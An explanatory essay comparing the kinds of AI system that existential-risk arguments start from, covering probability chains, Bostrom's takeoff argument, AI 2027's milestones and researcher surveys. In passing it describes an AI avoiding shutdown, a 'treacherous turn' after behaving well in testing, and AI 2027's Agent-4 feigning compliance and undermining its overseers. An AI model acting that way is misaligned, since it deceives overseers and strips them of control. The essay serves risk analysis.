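# Which kind of AI system an existential risk argument starts from: APS systems, AGI, transformative AI or superintelligence

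## What the first step of a risk argument does

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, and many of them set out the argument in steps. Typically, they argue that people will be able to build a certain kind of AI system by some date, that such systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, that some of these systems will gain power over humans by pursuing those goals, and that humans will fail to take it back. A risk chain is an argument of this form, in which the author judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

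The chain's opening concept is the kind of AI system whose arrival is the first step. The timeline step is the claim that this system will be feasible, or will exist, by a given date, and the alignment step is the claim about unintended goals. Authors have started their chains with superintelligence, artificial general intelligence, transformative AI, high-level machine intelligence and APS systems. Every later probability is conditional on the arrival of the system in the first step, so choosing a different system generally changes the probabilities throughout the chain.

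### Why the probabilities multiply

A web shop is the easiest place to see the arithmetic. Suppose 10% of visitors put something in the basket, and 30% of the people with something in the basket go on to pay. Then 3% of visitors pay. The 30% is a conditional probability, a share of the people who reached the basket and not of everyone who came to the site. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

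P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A)

A third step D adds the factor P(D | A and B), and each later step adds another in the same way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave each of his six premises a probability of this kind and multiplied them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the multiplication rule does not assume the steps are independent, though a common complaint is that it does. The conditional probabilities account for any dependence. If trouble at one step makes trouble at the next more likely, the forecaster assigns the next step a higher probability.

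The better-founded worry is that people are bad at estimating these probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his initial beliefs, instead of asking what he would believe about Trump after seeing him win the earlier ones. Yudkowsky also warned that people drift towards middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps makes anything look unlikely (ten steps at 80% each give about 11%). He added that people forget about other routes to the same outcome.

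Yudkowsky's "egregious" case was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He granted that all of these mistakes are possible, but said that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, and defended the method. He observed that businesses estimate their sales funnels this way and do a lot better than they would by guessing the final rate in one go. That seems a fair defence of multiplying the probabilities, but a weaker answer to the warning about other routes, because estimating the listed steps carefully doesn't account for a route that the list leaves out.

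### Five kinds of system

Superintelligence is the most demanding of the five concepts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most or all of the cognitive or economic work that humans do. Definitions vary a lot. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

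Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a change comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky wanted to pick out the AI developments that would matter most to the world, whether or not the systems resembled human minds.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term used in surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

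"APS system" is Carlsmith's term for an AI system that is advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over humans.

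### How capable the system has to be

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls superintelligence by far the highest bar among these milestones, but says it might follow the others quickly. TAI is a lower bar. Karnofsky thought that nearly any superintelligence, AGI or HLMI would also be transformative, but that a transformative AI need not be any of these. For example, an AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, yet be poor at most other things.

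Carlsmith also set the threshold for APS systems below human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, because he thought humans could lose control to systems that met none of those standards. He said he was erring towards a threshold "necessary" for danger over one "sufficient" for it. Some APS systems might therefore be fairly harmless, and a forecaster has to account for this when estimating the probabilities of the later steps.

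The same label can refer to different levels of capability. An earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), used HLMI for a machine that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues used it for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A probability of HLMI by a given year therefore means little without knowing which definition was used.

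The five concepts also can't be ranked so that any system meeting one meets all those below it. Karnofsky counts sufficiently advanced surveillance technology as transformative if it drives a big enough transition. Such technology need not make plans, so it could be TAI without being an APS system. An APS system that its developers kept switched off would not be TAI, because it would not transform anything.

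### What makes a system count

Concepts can describe similar levels of capability but require different kinds of evidence to show that such AI has arrived. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms, classifies AGI and superintelligence by the form of the system, TAI by its effects on society, and HLMI and APS systems by critical capabilities. When reading a risk argument, it helps to ask whether someone would check for the AI's arrival by looking at the tasks machines perform, what has happened to the world, or how the system thinks. HLMI is defined only by tasks, and TAI, in Karnofsky's short definition, only by effects on the world. APS has one condition about tasks and two about cognition.

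AGI falls into more than one of these groups, depending on who defines it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted AGI definitions by what each one counts as an achievement, then applied them to the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance, not under one based on a psychometric profile. Judging the claim under a definition based on economic substitution would require data on whether AI was replacing workers.

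Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI psychometrically. They adapted tests of human cognition in ten areas, from reasoning to auditory processing, weighted the areas equally, and scored GPT-5 at 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. They state that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could in principle take over an enormous amount of paid work while scoring below 100%, so a forecaster who thinks AGI means "AI that does the jobs" would be predicting a different event from one who uses this definition.

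### Feasible, existing, deployed

Even for a single kind of system, "arrival" can mean three things. A system is feasible when somebody could build it, exists when somebody has built it, and is deployed when people are using it in the real world. A system can be feasible long before it exists, just as engineers may know how to bridge a strait decades before anyone pays for the bridge.

Carlsmith's argument starts with the claim that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build APS systems. Whether anyone will have reason to build them is a later step, and deployment comes after that. Grace and colleagues also asked about feasibility, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in their definition of HLMI. They counted a narrower task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in under a year, whether or not the lab would choose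 to. They thought some respondents might still have taken adoption into account when answering a companion question about automating occupations, despite the same instruction.

By contrast, Karnofsky's short definition of TAI requires the AI to be in use, because AI cannot precipitate a new industrial revolution if nobody uses it. His longer definition is partly about capability, and includes AI that *could* do the work behind most full-time jobs at a similar cost to humans.

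People can only deploy a system that exists, and only a feasible system can exist. So for any one system and date, the probability of deployment is at most the probability of existence, which is at most the probability of feasibility. An argument that starts from feasibility therefore starts with the largest of these probabilities, but it needs a further step about whether anyone will build and use the system, which an argument that starts from deployment already includes in its first probability.

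### The part a chain leaves out

Let C be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and S the arrival of the system in the opening concept. Every future in which C happens is either one where S arrived or one where it didn't. Adding the two cases gives:

P(C) = P(S) · P(C | S) + P(not S) · P(C | not S)

A risk chain estimates the first product. The timeline step gives P(S), and the later steps together give P(C | S), or as much of it as their scenario covers. The second product is the residual risk, the probability of catastrophe from AI systems that do not meet the opening concept. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same kind of split, dividing futures by whether a civilization-scale disaster occurs, and insist that anyone who drops the second term must explicitly assume it is zero. Their second term includes outcomes such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control without such a disaster.

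Carlsmith acknowledged that his argument leaves out some risk. He called the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, noted that systems short of the APS definition might also seek power, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit his premises. That allowance also covers futures where APS systems arrive but one of his later premises fails, for instance because someone builds one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive.

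The size of the residual depends heavily on the definition of S. Superintelligence is a demanding concept, so a lot of AI falls outside it. Almost none falls outside the short definition of TAI because, as Carlsmith remarked, AI that disempowered all humans would count as transformative for that very reason. But with that definition, one has to judge what the AI would do before judging the timeline step, since transformation on that scale is, he wrote, "the result, not the cause".

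The arithmetic below gives S and C the same deadline. If S meant arrival by 2070 and C meant catastrophe at any time, "not S" would include every future in which the system first arrives after 2070, and the residual might be most of the risk.

### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster is considering a weaker system W and a stronger system S, where anything that counts as S also counts as W. She gives W an 80% chance of arriving by a given date and S a 40% chance. She thinks that only S could cause a catastrophe, and puts the total risk at 10%. Her forecast can be pictured as 100 equally likely futures. The last column changes one assumption, discussed below.

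| Futures | Number | Catastrophes if only S is dangerous | Catastrophes if W alone can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| S arrives, so W does too | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| W arrives but S does not | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither arrives | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 11 |

Suppose first that only S is dangerous. If the forecaster starts her chain with S, 40 futures contain that system and 10 of them end in catastrophe, so she calculates 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. If she starts with W, 80 futures contain that system and the same 10 end in catastrophe, so she calculates 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10. Her opinion about the world is the same in both cases, but the risk after arrival is half as large when she starts with W, because half of the futures with W never reach S.

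She could also state that transition explicitly as a bridge step, an added claim that leads from one kind of system to a more capable kind. The chance of S given W is 50%, so the chain becomes 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10.

Suppose a reader takes the 80% timeline for W and multiplies it by the 25% from a discussion of S. The result is 20%, twice what the forecaster believes, because the 25% was a share of 40 futures and the reader has applied it to 80. The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are the forecaster's and each is correct in its own chain. The opposite swap, 0.40 × 0.125, gives 5%, half the forecaster's estimate.

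The last column of the table has a different problem. If the forecaster decides that systems which meet W but fall short of S could also cause a catastrophe, and that this adds one percentage point, the true total becomes 11%. A chain from W includes the extra point, since 11 catastrophes in 80 futures is 13.75%, and 0.80 × 0.1375 = 0.11. A chain from S still gives 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Its numbers are all correct, but it leaves out the residual, the 60 futures without S, one of which ends in catastrophe.

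Starting from the weaker system covers more of the risk but makes the later steps harder to judge, because the forecaster has to average over futures that contain very different machines. The choice also affects which step a disagreement appears in. A sceptic might accept the 80% for W and the 25% risk given S, but think S has only a 4% chance of arriving in time, which makes his total risk 1%. If the argument starts from S, his doubt appears in the timeline step. If it starts from W, he agrees with the timeline step and his doubt appears as a 1.25% risk after W arrives, which could be mistaken for confidence that people will keep AI under control.

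If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, as these are, the opening concept affects each step but not the total, once she has counted the residual. A step from one chain therefore cannot simply be moved into another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that estimates with different conditioning events, time horizons or definitions of the outcome cannot go directly into one calculation. Carlsmith invites readers to replace his timeline step with their own forecast, and even to choose "a different milestone of AI progress". A reader who disagrees only about when APS systems will become feasible can change that one number and, unless the date itself alters the danger, keep the rest. Switching to HLMI or superintelligence means reassessing every later step.

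## Superintelligence in Bostrom's book and in AI 2027

Superintelligence is the oldest of these starting points. The mathematician I. J. Good used it in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

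Nick Bostrom, who quotes the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), thought Good might have been the first to state the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom expanded them into a full step-by-step account of the risk.

### Bostrom's chain

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, so a chess program doesn't count however well it plays. He describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimated that an emulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across a wide range of fields. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is much cleverer, somewhat as people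 are cleverer than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought that any one of these could eventually build the others. His definition therefore covers a huge population of fast, well-organised, human-level AIs as well as a single machine whose thoughts no one could understand.

He spread the argument over several chapters and did not multiply probabilities through it. Written as a chain, it goes roughly like this:

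1. Somebody builds AI with about human-level general intelligence.
2. The AI improves, through its developers' work and increasingly through its own, until it is superintelligent. This is the takeoff.
3. The first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let it take over the world.
4. It has final goals that are not humane.
5. Its makers fail to control it.
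6. It pursues its goals at humanity's expense, and people die out or permanently lose their future.

Whether the first system gets a decisive advantage depends on timing. If it goes from human level to superintelligence in a few days and its nearest rival is six months behind, it gains that advantage before the rival's takeoff begins. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will gain a decisive advantage.

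Bostrom supported the claim about goals with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent system could have making paperclips as its only final goal. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. These shared goals make control harder, because an AI that is weak enough for people to shut down has reason to behave well whatever its final goal is. Its good behaviour in testing is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Bostrom called the change in behaviour when such an AI becomes strong enough a treacherous turn.

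### What the starting point buys

Bostrom needs little further argument to show that a superintelligence, once it exists, could overpower humanity, because it would almost by definition be far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and research. An author who starts with a weaker system has to explain how it could overpower several billion people who already control the armies, the factories and the power supply. Bostrom's argument still requires that the superintelligence have some way of acting on the world and that no equally strong AIs hold it in check. But the objection that people would simply stop it is much weaker here than against an argument that starts from APS systems, AGI or transformative AI.

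In exchange, he has to show that human-level AI leads to superintelligence. Write H for human-level AI, S for superintelligence and C for catastrophe, and suppose that the route to S runs through H. The risk from superintelligence is then

P(H) · P(S | H) · P(C | S)

A sceptic can reject the middle step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, while accepting the other two. Surveys of AI researchers have asked about this step directly. Yudkowsky and Soares later avoided it by arguing about what would happen if superintelligence were built, without saying when.

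The bridge contains two claims that are easy to confuse, one about how far AI improves and one about how fast. Superintelligence that took a century to develop would satisfy "S given H", but rivals would have time to catch up and developers would have time to find out what goes wrong. Bostrom's third and fifth steps are far more plausible after a quick takeoff, so P(C | S) also depends on the speed.

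### Optimization power divided by recalcitrance

Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence requires. Early on, the design effort comes from the developers and the outside world. At the point Bostrom called the crossover, the system becomes the main source of its own improvement, and from then on every gain in its intelligence also increases optimization power.

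Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Developers might be one insight short of a working design, or they might already own far more hardware than the software needs, so many fast copies of a better program could run immediately. A system that had just learned to read well could learn the contents of the world's libraries. He concluded that a slow takeoff was less likely than a moderate one, lasting months or years, or a fast one, lasting days or less.

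Suppose that after the crossover the rate of design work is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, each extra unit of intelligence takes the same amount of work, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. But the system also works twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. More generally, if each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the one before, it takes *k*/2 times as long. With *k* = 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. With *k* = 4, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so growth is only linear.

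So even if each improvement is harder than the one before, that alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on how much harder each improvement is and whether research effort actually keeps pace with the AI's intelligence.

### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that AI agents able to improve themselves will rapidly surpass ordinary human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has given good enough reasons to believe them.

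One of his reasons was that good ideas become harder to find. He cited the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That finding is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed only about 1.15 times as much research as the one before. If research effort had doubled along with chip density, as it might if the researchers were programs running on the chips, progress would have sped up enormously.

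I think two of Thorstad's other points are stronger objections than the chip history alone, because they undermine that condition.

Research needs experiments, and experiments need chips, electricity and time, so an AI that thinks twice as fast does not necessarily discover twice as much. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, steady gains in performance have taken exponentially more computing power. If one doubling of intelligence required ten doublings of hardware, each doubling of intelligence would need about four times as much research as the one before, and growth would slow down. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so it is hard to say whether growth would slow down in this way.

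The philosophical half of a published reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one that needs less extreme growth, and argues that the weaker version is nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right for Bostrom's conclusion. An AI well ahead of every human strategist might be enough for his later steps, even if it never became orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The empirical half defends the claim of strong growth in machine learning specifically, where software may improve more easily than chips.

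Some of that software progress may depend on having more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers who measured such techniques while their computing power was growing would overestimate how much progress they could make with a fixed number of chips. Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone, but guesses that the effect is small because AI companies probably remeasure their progress every few months.

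### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) objected to the logic of the argument instead. They reduced it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon argued that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the orthogonality premise it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. In the superintelligence premise it means general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to think about whether a task is worth doing. The argument is invalid if the meanings differ, and they said that at least one premise is false if the meanings are the same.

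A chess program that has to win a match searches for good moves and never considers cutting off its opponent's electricity. To escape human control, it would need to consider options beyond the board, which Müller and Cannon call widening the frame. But a machine that can do this could presumably also consider whether winning at chess matters, and then it is not obvious that any goal could survive its reflection.

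In stating the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's book uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. That is enough for a machine built to win at chess to find the power cable, since cutting the power is a means of winning. The machine may also reflect on its goal, but it will use its current goals to decide whether to change it, and by those standards giving up chess looks like a mistake. It can understand the case for a different goal without wanting to adopt it.

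Cannon presented the paper on the forum LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, where discussion turned to whether instrumental reasoning alone could lead a machine to seek more and more power. Müller and Cannon held that this was the point in dispute, and that instrumental intelligence was not enough for existential risk. They accepted that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

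The charge of invalidity looks weak if Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" can serve in both premises. The argument still has a gap, though. The orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence *could* have almost any goal, but the alignment step requires a claim about which goals it is *likely* to have, and that depends on how people train it. Starting from a list of capacities, as Carlsmith does with APS systems, avoids having to settle what "intelligence" means but doesn't fill this gap.

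### The dated milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, divides Bostrom's path from human-level AI to superintelligence into smaller steps. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over more and more of the company's own research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) supplied the scenario's numbers in *Takeoff Forecast*, assuming that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stays fixed afterwards.

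| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date (80% interval) | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of a company's best coder, 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, at that speed and in those numbers | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 times |
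| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly beyond the best human's | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human professional | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | n/a | 2,000 times |

AI 2027 defines "vastly" in its description of superintelligence to mean that the AI must be twice as far above the best professional in a field as that professional is above the median one. Its early milestones rely on speed and numbers, like Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence, and later ones add quality.

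For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help, and how much the AI at each end of the gap would speed up their work. A simulation then raised the speed-up gradually from the first value to the second. Going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take 4 years of human work, which shrinks to about ten months at 5 times the speed and two months at 25 times. The simulated median was 0.3 years, or about four months.

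AI 2027 guesses that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to run next. This guess quantifies the bottleneck problem that Thorstad raised.

The forecast depends almost entirely on the speed-ups. Without AI, humans would need about 118 years to cross the three gaps. With a constant fivefold speed-up from AI, crossing them would take around 24 years instead of one. The human-only estimates are also uncertain. The 80% interval for getting from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

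Even if a superhuman coder exists in March 2027, the forecast gives at least a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100, assuming that training compute doesn't grow. The scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027, is one path through a very wide distribution and is faster than the authors' median.

By dividing the path to superintelligence into stages, AI 2027 also places the alignment failure earlier. Bostrom's argument turns on the superintelligence's goals. In AI 2027, the failure starts with Agent-4, a misaligned AI that does AI research. It pretends to comply, undermines its overseers and prepares to shape the goals of its successor, Agent-5. The humans' last good chance to intervene comes before superintelligence exists. The scenario therefore depends less on what a superintelligence could do to people and more on whether a company would notice that a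 somewhat weaker AI was deceiving it.

### How the forecast changed

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. One extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take a human. The other starts from the date when AI is expected to master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds estimates of the time needed to close the gaps between the benchmark and real work. Later updates to the model noticeably lengthened Lifland's timelines, though he still gave a substantial probability to superhuman coders by 2027.

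A larger revision came in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combined timelines and takeoff in a single model and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. A big reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before coding was fully automated. The bridge depends on the same kind of judgement, so someone who becomes more sceptical about AI's usefulness in research should usually expect both a later superhuman coder and a slower takeoff after it.

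Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. It is listed among METR's *Notes*.

### Faster progress in pretraining

Evidence about the bridge came from inside an AI company in November 2026, when OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted unseen text from its own codebase. OpenAI tested the models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure is loss, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

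This might be the early part of a takeoff, but a company might also see it after fixing a problem. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its difficulties, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and trained on computing power that had built up in the meantime. If the cause is a backlog, the curve should flatten again in 2027 as the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop should keep it steep or make it steeper.

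Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models improved a great deal. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts that it is one.

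In 2026 the mismatch runs the other way, with loss breaking from its trend while two broad indices of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. To explain this, METR researchers proposed in December the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The capability indices matter more than loss for a takeoff argument, because its later steps depend on what the AI can do.

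Anthropic's models began improving faster on a capability index in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding agents, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. Both speedups could be a one-off effect of large-scale reinforcement learning that reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links an earlier acceleration, on three of four measures, to the arrival of reasoning models.

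METR also did an assessment inside Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and judged the risk of even faster acceleration to be significant. METR described this as a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

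### Choosing experiments

The forecast for *AI 2027* treated choosing experiments as harder to automate than coding, and as the main work a superhuman coder would leave to people. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks and gave each participant, a model or a human expert, 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent implemented the experiments for everyone. They recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the human baseline.

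The main measure was the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

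The final scores did not accelerate. On this measure, which ignores how much computing power was used, models' performance doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period. Both results can be true because research on a fixed problem tends to slow down as the easy gains run out, so a model that is only slightly better may reach the expert's final score in half the time. Which measure matters for takeoff depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, using them twice as efficiently helps a lot, even when the final answers improve slowly.

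When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, rose from 51% to 88%. They called the substitution naive. It assumes that the three-month doubling will continue and that the results carry over to research at the leading companies. A trend less than a year old is weak support for the first assumption. The results may also not carry over, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and real research often has neither.

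TasteVal also gives the participant a problem, whereas a superhuman AI researcher would have to find its own. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written research proposals with what scientists in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the scientists on broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Models were also worse than people at judging proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time when choosing between two AI safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. A company whose AI excels at experiments but not at choosing problems could still move much faster, with its scientists setting the direction and large teams of agents doing the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected roughly that arrangement at the superhuman coder stage, three milestones before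 superintelligence.

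## Human-level machine intelligence in surveys of AI researchers

In Bostrom's argument, human-level AI is a stage on the way to superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked about 550 researchers when they expected AI to reach that stage and what they thought would follow. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports the answers of the 170 who replied.

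### Müller and Bostrom's three questions

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid loaded terms such as "artificial general intelligence". In their survey, HLMI only had to match a typical person in most professions. They later thought that they should perhaps have explained whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people have.

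They asked respondents three questions. The first was by which years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. The other two assumed that HLMI exists. Respondents estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years, and then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

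| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Existential catastrophe, given HLMI (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

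The three questions cover, in order, when HLMI will arrive, whether superintelligence will follow, and how good or bad the outcome will be. The outcome question assumes only HLMI, so its answers already average over futures with and without superintelligence. Multiplying all three answers as steps in one risk chain therefore counts the uncertainty about superintelligence twice. The median respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2075, and multiplying that by the 18% from the outcome question gives a risk of about 16%. Multiplying again by 62%, the mean answer to the superintelligence question, would wrongly reduce the risk to 10%.

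This mistake is easy to make because Müller and Bostrom discuss the outcome question under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". Adding superintelligence to the chain requires the risk *given superintelligence*, which they didn't ask about. If only a superintelligence that arrived within 30 years of HLMI could cause the catastrophe, that risk would be roughly 18/62, or 29%.

The four groups' median dates for HLMI were within ten years of each other. But the AGI conference-goers gave superintelligence a 90% chance, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors, and thought catastrophe three times as likely. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about what would happen after HLMI arrived.

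The sample is a weak basis for claims about expert opinion. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group came from a conference on building general intelligence, a specialised area of the field. Some sceptics also stayed away, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to settle much.

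### Larger surveys and a stricter definition

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led a series of much larger surveys. The first, run in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), got 352 replies from researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. She and her colleagues repeated it in 2022, with 738 replies, and in 2023, when they invited researchers who had published at any of six venues and got 2,778. The response rate fell from 21% to 15% over the three rounds. A fourth round followed in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon".

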